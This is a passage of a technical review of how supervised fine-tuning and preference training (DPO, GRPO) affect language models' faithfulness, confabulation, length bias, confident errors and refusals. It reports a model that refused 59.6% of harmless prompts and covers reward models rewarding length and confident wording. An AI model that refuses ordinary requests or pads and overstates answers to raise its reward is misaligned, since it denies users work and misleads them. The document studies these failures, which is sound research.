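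*InstructReplay* (2026) reports the same kind of damage in three newer models. After they were fine-tuned on 9,600 short factual questions and answers, their scores on benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, changed by no more than three points. On one reasoning benchmark, the share of answers that the scoring program could not parse rose from 6% to 45%. The models seem to have kept most of their knowledge but learned to reply tersely.

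Wu and colleagues probably found a larger loss of faithfulness than an ordinary instruction set would cause, because they removed every instruction example that came with its own passage. The second stage of training therefore gave the model no practice at using a document. Still, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Instruction-tuned models were generally no more likely than their base versions, and often less likely, to go along with a prompt that contradicted their memory, though Qwen3-8B was an exception. Developers' instruction tuning often includes preference training, so this comparison doesn't show that supervised data alone caused the difference.

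### What mixing repairs

The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of data at once. The table shows what Wu and colleagues got from Vicuna-7B.

| Training | Abstractive faithfulness | Extractive faithfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna-7B as released) | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Passage-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Passage-based tasks mixed with instructions | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
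| Mixed, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Although Wu and colleagues call mixing a strong but sub-optimal baseline, it recovered nearly all of the lost instruction following and lowered faithfulness on abstractive tasks by only 0.02.

RESET is their own addition. The mixed model writes several answers to each training prompt, using different sampling settings, and automatic judges score each one:

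$$\text{score}=s_{\text{task}}+2\,s_{\text{goal}}$$

Here $s_{\text{task}}$ measures performance on the task, and $s_{\text{goal}}$ measures faithfulness for passage-based prompts and instruction following for the rest. A further round of SFT uses the best answer to each prompt, for a total of 8,000 examples. RESET-S samples more answers per prompt and keeps only 2,000 examples. The method is supervised, but it ranks answers as preference training does and then trains only on the best ones.

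The gain from 0.80 to 0.92 warrants some caution because Wu and colleagues used the same faithfulness measure to select the training answers and to grade the final model. Faithfulness also rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on a summarization dataset they kept out of training. That shows the benefit extends to new material, but the model could still have learned to score well on the measure without becoming as faithful as the scores suggest. They did not use human raters to check.

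Adding general data does not reliably prevent other losses. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared training on legal data with training on the same amount of general data. The general data reduced some losses and made others worse. Mixing worked for Wu and colleagues, perhaps because their mixture included practice at the skills they wanted to protect, such as using a passage.

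### When transfer runs one way

Instructions and passage-based tasks damaged each other, but many pairs of tasks are lopsided. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, generated eight types of task from a single set of 110 neuroscience papers, so that the tasks differed mainly in what they asked. Each training run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen types, and left out the type under test. Across 751 runs, they varied the mixture and the model, and estimated the effect of each type with

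$$y_T(M)=\mu_T+\sum_{S}\beta_{S\to T}\,z_S+\varepsilon$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is accuracy on the target task $T$ after training on the mixture $M$, and $\mu_T$ is a constant for that target. $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture includes task type $S$ and 0 if not, $\beta_{S\to T}$ is the effect of including it, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Siboni and Rostami then compare each effect with that of an average task type.

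The effects in the two directions differed reliably in 14 of 28 task pairs on Qwen3-32B and 13 of 28 on Mistral-24B. They had clearly opposite signs in 3 pairs on Qwen3-32B and 4 on Mistral-24B. On Qwen3-32B, for instance, replacing an average task type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require two pieces of evidence, by 5.3 points, while adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. On a second, smaller set of medical abstracts, the effects differed by direction in 9 pairs and had clearly opposite signs in none.

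A single task type can also cancel most of the benefit of the others. Training Qwen3-32B on every task type except multi-hop questions raised its multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. Also dropping critiques of research methods and two other types brought it to 34%. Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions for eight such changes to the mixture before running them. The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. The filtered mixtures lowered scores on the other tasks by an average of 2.4 points. They also gave the model more examples of each remaining type, which may account for part of the multi-hop gain.

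None of these results measure faithfulness. The study counted free-text answers as correct if they were similar enough to a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini, and no one checked their claims against the papers, so an answer with one wrong detail could pass. The study is good evidence that developers should test each direction of transfer separately, but it doesn't show that dropping a task reduces confabulation.

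### Whether the order matters

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to teach three models to decline unsafe requests and questions they couldn't answer. It trained them on the two datasets in either order, or shuffled together. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers on TriviaQA. The models declined the rest.

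| Model | Before training | Knowledge refusal first | Safety refusal first | Shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 correct, 19.8 wrong | 57.5 correct, 12.0 wrong | 42.2 correct, 8.3 wrong | 37.9 correct, 14.2 wrong |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 correct, 30.3 wrong | 44.8 correct, 11.6 wrong | 41.1 correct, 15.3 wrong | 40.3 correct, 18.6 wrong |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2 correct, 19.6 wrong | 67.5 correct, 8.8 wrong | 43.6 correct, 11.5 wrong | 42.7 correct, 16.2 wrong |

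Teaching knowledge refusal first preserved the most correct answers in all three models, and shuffling preserved the fewest. For Llama, the order mostly changed how often the model answered. When it answered, it was right 83% of the time with knowledge refusal first and 84% with safety refusal first.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers broadly when it comes first. The contents of the safety data may matter as much as the order of training, because the data also discourages refusals of harmless requests. With knowledge-refusal training alone, Llama refused 59.6% of harmless prompts on a safety test and answered 51.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Adding safety training afterward changed those figures to 15.2% and 57.5%. The safety training seems to have corrected over-refusal from the first stage, which a different safety dataset might not do. Refusal and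 confabulation may also be hard to separate inside the model. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) traces both partly to the same attention heads and finds that reducing hallucination can weaken safety refusals.

Siboni and Rostami tested a general rule of training on the more helpful task last. It worked for one of five pairs of tasks. Training Qwen3-4B on critiques first and definitions last gave multi-hop accuracy 7.8 points higher than training on the same examples shuffled. For another pair, following the rule scored 5.5 points lower than the opposite order. Order can matter, but developers have to find the right one by trial.

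### Preference training has the same problem

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDPO*, trained models that take video, audio and text. Their method adds two losses to ordinary DPO, one for video and one for audio. The video loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w\mid V,A)}{\rho(y_w\mid V^-,A)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the same ratio as in the DPO loss, $V$ is the video, $V^-$ is the same video with noise added, and $A$ is the audio. The loss contains the same chosen answer $y_w$ twice, and it falls when the clean video raises that answer's probability more than the noisy video does. The audio loss works the same way with noisy audio.

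The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni with each loss alone and with the full method, then asked each version whether absent objects and sounds were present. The table shows how often each version correctly answered "no".

| Training | Questions on visuals | Questions on audio | Questions on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 78.0% | 90.5% |
| Audio loss only | 82.5% | 82.5% | 93.5% |
| Video loss only | 88.5% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
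| Both losses and text DPO | 89.5% | 83.5% | 94.5% |

Video-only training made the model much more likely to report sounds that weren't there. One possible reason is that the audio is identical on both sides of the video loss, so using it doesn't help the model reduce that loss. The harm from audio-only training is less certain. The scores move in half-point steps, as they would with 200 questions per group, so a four-point drop would be about eight answers.

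Joint training removed the harm in both directions, but the full method also includes the ordinary DPO loss on text. Text DPO alone improved these three scores by only 0.5 to 3 points, so it is unlikely to explain the whole recovery. The experiment doesn't include a run with the audio and video losses but no text DPO, which would show how much of the recovery depends on text DPO.

Training for one preference objective can also weaken an earlier one. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B for one objective and then another. They measured how often training had strengthened the model's preference for the better of two fixed answers, where 50% means no net change. For helpfulness, this fell from 66.1% to 55.4% after training for harmlessness. Instruction following and honesty helped each other in either order. The updates for the second objective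 were close to perpendicular to those for the first, so the declines don't seem to come from directly opposed updates. They did not test factual accuracy or score any generated text.

Mixing in examples that use a supplied document is the best-supported way to protect grounding, because Wu and colleagues measured its effect on faithfulness directly. Joint objectives are a sensible choice for models with several kinds of input, though the evidence comes from a single ablation. Filtering or ordering the training data can produce large gains, but both methods require trial runs on the developer's own data. Shuffling all the data together is a poor default when the training involves refusals.

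### Side effects for the same benefit

Thede and colleagues made the broadest comparison of side effects. They adapted seven models to legal and medical work and tracked a wide range of general abilities. Under matched training conditions, these abilities fell by an average of 12.66% with SFT and 2.71% with DPO. Running DPO after SFT recovered some of the loss. Faithfulness fell only slightly under either method. The larger losses from SFT were in areas such as multilingual ability, level of detail and willingness to answer underspecified requests.

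The comparison matched the training conditions but not how much the model gained from each method. A method that changes a model less will usually damage it less, but may also teach it less. Thede and colleagues saw this trade-off when they limited SFT by training fewer parameters or by blending the trained model with the original. Both reduced the side effects, but the model also improved less on legal tasks.

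Studies of reinforcement learning come closer to comparing methods at equal gains on the new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than SFT when performance on the new task was similar. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues also found an advantage at a similar gain, in their case over SFT on the model's own answers. But these studies tested reinforcement learning on fresh answers, not DPO on a fixed set of pairs. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the whole difference in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues came from on-policy data, and none of it from pushing down bad answers. If that holds more widely, DPO on other models' answers may not share the advantage.

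*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than such comparisons suggest. Researchers often use one fixed training recipe, or choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task, without checking how much performance drops on other tasks. The paper cites evidence that a smaller learning rate can reduce forgetting with comparable gains on the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, however, a smaller rate reduced forgetting, but the gain on the new task stayed lower even with more training.

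None of these studies compares the side effects of SFT and DPO after both have reduced confabulation by the same amount. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) comes closest. It found that, in code completion, SFT on the chosen answers alone reduced invented code about as well as the best method that also used rejected answers. On a 3-billion-parameter model, SFT was also safer for general code completion, so DPO's smaller side effects in *CapTrack* may not carry over to training aimed at confabulation.

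## Why do preference rewards favour long and confident answers?

The two answers in a preference pair rarely differ only in accuracy. One is usually also longer or more confident, and the label doesn't show which difference led to the rater's choice. If raters pick the longer answer slightly more often, a model can raise its reward by writing more, even if what it adds is false. Researchers call this length bias. Confident wording can raise the reward in the same way.

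### How a small preference for length grows

The bias starts with the people or models who judge the answers. They can see length and tone at a glance, but checking twenty claims takes a long time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall preference scores underweight factual errors, and that raters prefer more assertive answers. AI judges show similar biases. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier test of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers.

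A reward model trained on such judgments can depend on length even more than the judges did. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models by reinforcement learning on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human ratings, average answer length rose from 100 tokens after SFT to 230 after reinforcement learning. When the researchers compared rewards only within 20-token length bands, just 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT remained. For synthetic dialogues, 27% remained, and for technical questions, where the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, 53% did.

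They also replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one. But the judges didn't simply prefer longer answers. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT gave longer text than the length-only training did, but won only 48% of the time.

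Balancing the preference data by length did not solve the problem. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model had apparently learned little besides length. On the synthetic dialogues, the correlation barely changed.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. In one of the dialogue datasets that Park and colleagues used, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. DPO models trained on such data wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the training data. The answers grew longer as $\beta$, the constant that holds the model near its reference model, got smaller.

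Part of the explanation is in the loss. DPO scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability, and the logarithm of that ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\rho(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training makes every token 1% more likely. The summed log-probability rises by about 0.5 for a 50-token answer and by about 2 for a 200-token answer. The loss therefore falls when the longer answer is the chosen one, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better, and rises when the longer answer is the rejected one. These effects would cancel in a perfectly balanced dataset, but most datasets lean slightly towards long chosen answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO is sensitive to length and proposes a modified loss that shortened answers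 by 10–40% while improving performance.

### When the reward rises and precision falls

The table shows how several invented rewards would score two answers. The short one makes 10 claims, 9 of them correct, and the long one makes 20 claims, 16 of them correct.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 9 | 16 |
| False claims | 1 | 4 |
| Factual precision | 90% | 80% |
| Reward of 1 per claim, true or false | 10 | 20 |
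| Reward of 1 per correct claim, minus 1 per false claim | 8 | 12 |
| Reward of 1 per correct claim, minus 3 per false claim | 6 | 4 |

A judge who never notices errors scores the long answer twice as high. Even a judge who catches every error prefers it if the penalty for a false claim equals the credit for a correct one. Training on either judge's scores would lower precision by 10 points and quadruple the number of false claims. The judge who catches every error would prefer the short answer only if the penalty were more than 7/3 of the credit. A penalty that large may be reasonable for medical advice and too high for film recommendations, but an ordinary preference label doesn't record how heavily to penalise false claims.

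Precision does tend to fall with length, though less steeply than in this example. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. Small drops in precision can still mean many more errors. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the 200-word biographies contain 2.8 times as many false claims as the 100-word ones, and the 500-word biographies contain 8.6 times as many.

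Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the model running out of facts it has learned well. Precision fell further when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. Early mistakes had little effect on later precision. When the researchers put a false detail into the first sentence of a biography, precision in the rest was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without it.

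Other experiments found that errors do spread. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that almost all the models it tested answered factual questions less accurately inside a long answer than in a single sentence, and that consecutive errors made a further error more likely. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on generated tasks in areas such as mathematics, code and logic. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, and length separately reduced accuracy to a limited extent. These tasks do not test knowledge of the world. That may explain some of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, because a line of code depends more on what comes before it than a fact such as a person's birthplace does.

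Longer answers can also raise precision if the added claims are easy to get right. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that when an answer's key claim was wrong, precision started low and rose as the answer went on, because each further true claim reduced the share that were false. A user who asked only for the key fact is no better off. Precision is therefore an incomplete measure of a model whose answer lengths have changed.

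A judge's factuality score may also reward length. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with several forms of preference training on LLaMA-7B. All the methods scored about equally on factuality for prompts like those in training. On less familiar prompts, SFT scored lowest, while DPO and KTO (which learns from answers individually marked good or bad) scored highest. But for instructions, the judge's definition of factuality was accuracy and completeness, and longer answers have an advantage on completeness, so the result doesn't show that DPO produced fewer false claims.

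### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues built a correction into DPO. They subtracted a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeated the derivation of the loss. The result is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\right)\right]$$

The term $\alpha|y_w|$ discourages length despite its plus sign. When the chosen answer is the longer one, the term has already lowered the loss, so training does less to make that answer more likely than it would if the chosen answer were shorter. The corrected models stayed much closer to the SFT model's answer lengths. At matched lengths, they also beat standard DPO by up to about 20 percentage points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4.

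Developers have since trained reward models on data curated to remove the bias, but have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a padded correct one of about 480. An older reward model strongly preferred the padded answers. Several newer ones preferred the shorter answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

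To reduce the length bias, they average the reward model's internal activations separately for padded and concise answers, take the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove that direction before the model computes a reward. They tested this by having each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to a problem. The average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same problem fell in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

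Length bias should be measured among answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers preference training compares. A companion paper, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), re-examined an earlier correction that adjusts rewards using the overall relation between reward and length. Across all prompts together, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured short answers on one benchmark and long ones on another after the correction.

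Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy, with the probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one dropping from 0.72 to 0.65. None of this happened without the penalty, and scores on a multiple-choice test did not change.

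One likely reason is that hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them. That would explain the rise in confidence better than it explains the 15-point loss of accuracy. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none had measured the trained model's confidence. A developer who checks only that answers got shorter would miss both the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy.

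### Rewarding precision alone

To discourage padding, a developer could reward factual precision (the share of claims that are correct) instead of preferences, but this would encourage the model to say little and state only easy facts. An answer with a single correct claim scores 100%, which is higher than both answers in the worked example.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to reward precision without encouraging short or irrelevant answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, using GRPO with the reward

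$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that an automatic fact-checker finds support for in web search results. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each extra claim add less than the one before. The third equals $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and zero otherwise. Answers in the wrong format score −1. The usual fact-checking program took about two minutes per answer, so the team rewrote it to run in under five seconds.

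In the worked example, the precision term is 0.818 for the short answer and 0.762 for the long one. With $\lambda=0.01$, the short answer still scores well above the long one. With $\lambda=0.1$, the two are almost tied, at 1.048 and 1.045. With $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$, the settings for the main model, the long answer scores higher, by 0.862 to 0.818, if the judge prefers it, but not the short answer, to the original model's answer. A judge that favours longer answers could therefore bring the bias back.

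The table shows averages over six long-answer benchmarks. The win rate comes from a separate judge, GPT-4o, which compared each model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward used in GRPO | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
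| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When only precision was rewarded, these models' supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, although Chen and colleagues warn that such a reward can make models say less. The 1 in the denominator may have helped a little, since it gives a lone correct claim a score of only 0.5. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the models added general truths that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

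Answers did get shorter in the supervised stage. To prepare for GRPO, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and ran SFT on the one with the highest precision. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell to 17.5. So selecting supervised data by precision can favour short answers too.

They also ran DPO after the same SFT stage. The two responses in each pair differed by more than 10 points in precision but by no more than about 10% in length, so that the model could not learn to be brief. DPO reached 67.8% precision, with 25.7 supported claims and a win rate of 37.8%. The main GRPO model had almost the same precision and a much higher win rate, but its reward included relevance, which the DPO pairs did not account for. GRPO trained on precision alone is a fairer comparison, and it beat DPO by about 2 points in precision and 6 in win rate. So most of the main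 model's lead over DPO in win rate seems to come from what its reward measured.

No human checked these results, and similar fact-checkers both trained and graded the models. The main model's reward has no explicit term for detail, so its 29.0 supported claims come from the other two terms. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a learned preference reward and a length penalty to a checklist of facts. With either method, the developer has to decide how much to reward each additional correct claim.

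### Confidence in words and in probabilities

Reward models also give higher scores to confident wording. Fein and colleagues added the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A model trained on such rewards learns to drop its hedges whether or not it is likely to be right. As with length, removing the internal direction for hedging reduced the bias in all five reward models. Rewarding models for declining to answer is a more direct remedy.

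A model can also be confident in the sense of giving its answer a high probability, whatever the wording. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this on 22,267 short factual questions. For an answer $y$, confidence is the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$\bar p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

The researchers counted an answer as confident if $\bar p$ was at least 0.95. Systems that send doubtful answers to a person often use a threshold like this, so the person never sees the confident errors. Asking again may not help, since about 68% of the confident errors recurred when they resampled the answers.

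The clearest evidence comes from Tulu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with a version released publicly after every stage of training. The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions.

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Accuracy among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
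| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Confident errors became nearly fourteen times as common, and confident correct answers nearly four times as common. Most of the increase in confident errors therefore came from the model being confident far more often, on 28% of questions instead of 7%. Its confident answers also became less reliable, but the fall in their accuracy from 96% to 87% is much smaller than the fourteenfold rise suggests. These figures don't show that the model gave more wrong answers overall.

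Other training stages also increased confident errors. SFT quadrupled them before any preference pairs were used, and DPO then multiplied them by 2.4. The last stage increased them further, although its rewards came from automatic checks, which do not depend on anyone's taste for confident prose.

Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after tuning. The exact multiples are unreliable, since the increase for Qwen3-8B is 35-fold in one comparison and 10-fold in another. Part of the increase comes from the chat format, but when the tuned models received plain prompts, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models.

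Zephyr, a second series with public stages, is harder to interpret because answer length changed along with the training. Wrong answers averaged 3 tokens for the base model, 12 or 13 after SFT and 41 after DPO, while the share of confident errors was 0.84%, 0.06% and 2.99% respectively. The dip after SFT is probably an artefact, because full sentences contain words that the model could easily have replaced with others, and these lower the average. In very long answers, the average can instead be too high. If a model is certain of every token except one, to which it gives a probability of 0.5, then $\bar p$ is 0.79 for a 3-token answer and 0.98 for a 40-token answer. The longer answer counts as confident even if the uncertain token is the fact the user asked for.

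The researchers cite the model's certainty about the first token as a measure that length cannot distort, and this certainty increased greatly at each stage. But the first token of a full sentence is often a word like "The", so we can infer little about the fact from certainty about that token. Tulu 3 is mostly free of this problem because its answers averaged about three tokens at every stage.

### Putting a ceiling on the margin

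Huang and colleagues trace the effect of DPO to its loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. If the gap is $m=\beta\log(\rho(y_w)/\rho(y_l))$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its slope, $-\sigma(-m)$, shrinks toward zero as $m$ grows but never reaches it, so the model can keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain, even about a fact it hasn't learned. The SFT loss similarly keeps falling until the probability of the target reaches 1.

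Their remedy is to cap the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\min(m,M)\right)\right],\qquad M=3.8\,\exp\left(-\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\log|V|}\right)$$

$H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, which is high when the model is unsure, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once $m$ exceeds the ceiling $M$, the pair has no further effect on training. The ceiling is lower when the reference model is less certain.

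They tested this on Mistral-7B, starting from an instruction-tuned version that made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

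The main result is a 35.3% reduction in confident errors after eight passes. After one pass, the reduction is 2.4%, and standard DPO had added only 15 confident errors to the starting model's total. The cap mainly prevents the damage from training too long, and stopping early would prevent most of that damage too. Ten passes of the capped version left 9% fewer confident errors than one pass of standard DPO, at the same accuracy.

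## Which does more for long factual answers when both are varied?

Most experiments change only the supervised data or only the preference training, so they can't show which does more. In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues changed each alone and then both together. The experiment is old and used Llama 2, and its precision figures would look poor today, but few later studies are designed so well for this question.

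### More accurate text, less accurate model

Lin and colleagues first ran a pilot with the 7-billion-parameter model. The model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and ten more with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They then trained the model on these texts in several ways and tested the resulting versions on 183 other people, without passages in the prompt.

| Llama-2 7B | Factual precision | Correct claims | False claims |
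|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers from memory, more accurate one chosen | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answer written with documents chosen over one from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

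The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, yet training on them made the model less accurate, with a small loss for SFT and a very large one for DPO. Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to facts that the model did not know. The model may also have learned to produce the kind of detail that documents make possible, even without having them. After DPO on the document-based biographies, it made about 48 claims per biography, compared with about 35 for the untrained model with documents and 36 without.

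Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, using a variant of DPO and different factual questions. Before training, 49.2% of the model's sentences were correct. Training on pairs in which Llama wrote the chosen answer with a reference document and the rejected answer without one lowered this to 39.4% and more than doubled the number of sentences, from 937 to 2,224 over the 177 test questions. Training on pairs written by another model, InternLM2 7B, raised the share of correct sentences to 59.4%, and training on pairs that Llama wrote entirely from memory raised it to 77.5%.

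The source of the training text can matter more than the choice between SFT and DPO. In the pilot, the best and the worst of the trained models both used DPO and scored 18 points apart, and the two SFT models fell between them.

### Four combinations at 70 billion parameters

The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and general instructions. For standard SFT, Lin and colleagues took 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant with answers written by people. For the new version, they used a model to pick out the 1,013 prompts that called for facts, and replaced the human answers to those prompts with answers the pretrained model had written. The remaining prompts, including creative ones, kept their human answers.

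The standard preference stage started from about 20,000 extra prompts. The SFT model wrote four answers to each and scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a pair. The new version added 3,000 to 4,000 factuality pairs on the fact-seeking prompts. For these pairs, a fact-checker with access to Wikipedia scored the answers, and the most and least precise were paired. Lin and colleagues dropped a factuality pair if its two answers differed much in helpfulness.

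The table shows factual precision for the four combinations, with the gain over the standard recipe in brackets. Alpaca Fact has 241 fact-seeking instructions from a general benchmark, and FAVA has 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from several sources.

| | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT, standard DPO | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Standard SFT, DPO with factuality pairs added | 44.9% (+2.6) | 45.0% (+3.4) | 56.4% (+3.5) |
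| New SFT data, standard DPO | 46.3% (+4.0) | 43.9% (+2.3) | 55.0% (+2.1) |
| Both changes | 47.9% (+5.6) | 48.7% (+7.1) | 58.9% (+6.0) |

The new SFT data did more on biographies, and the factuality pairs did more on the other two tests. The gap between them is never more than 1.4 points, which could easily be noise in a single training run with so few prompts. It is safer to conclude that the two changes work better together, since this holds on all three tests and the combined gain is always close to the sum of the separate ones.

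The gaps are wider without the helpfulness pairs. SFT on the new data, with no preference training, scored 49.5% on biographies, 41.4% on Alpaca Fact and 54.2% on FAVA. Standard SFT followed by DPO on factuality pairs alone scored 47.1%, 48.2% and 57.9%. One possible reason SFT on the new data led only on biographies is that they include many obscure people, about whom a model can say little that is true, so a tendency to supply unfamiliar detail does the most harm there. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

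The 49.5% is also higher than the 47.9% for the full method, because the helpfulness pairs lowered precision on biographies regardless of which SFT data was used first. The pretrained model, with five example biographies in its prompt, had higher precision than any of these models, at 53.1%. However, it gave 15.3 correct claims per biography, compared with 25.9 for the full method.

The comparison favours preference training in one way, because only the factuality pairs used a fact-checker. The new SFT answers were not filtered, so they kept any errors the pretrained model had made. The comparison also favours SFT in one way, because each SFT model generated and scored the answers for its own preference pairs. Changing the SFT data therefore changed the pairs too, which may explain some of the gain in the third row.

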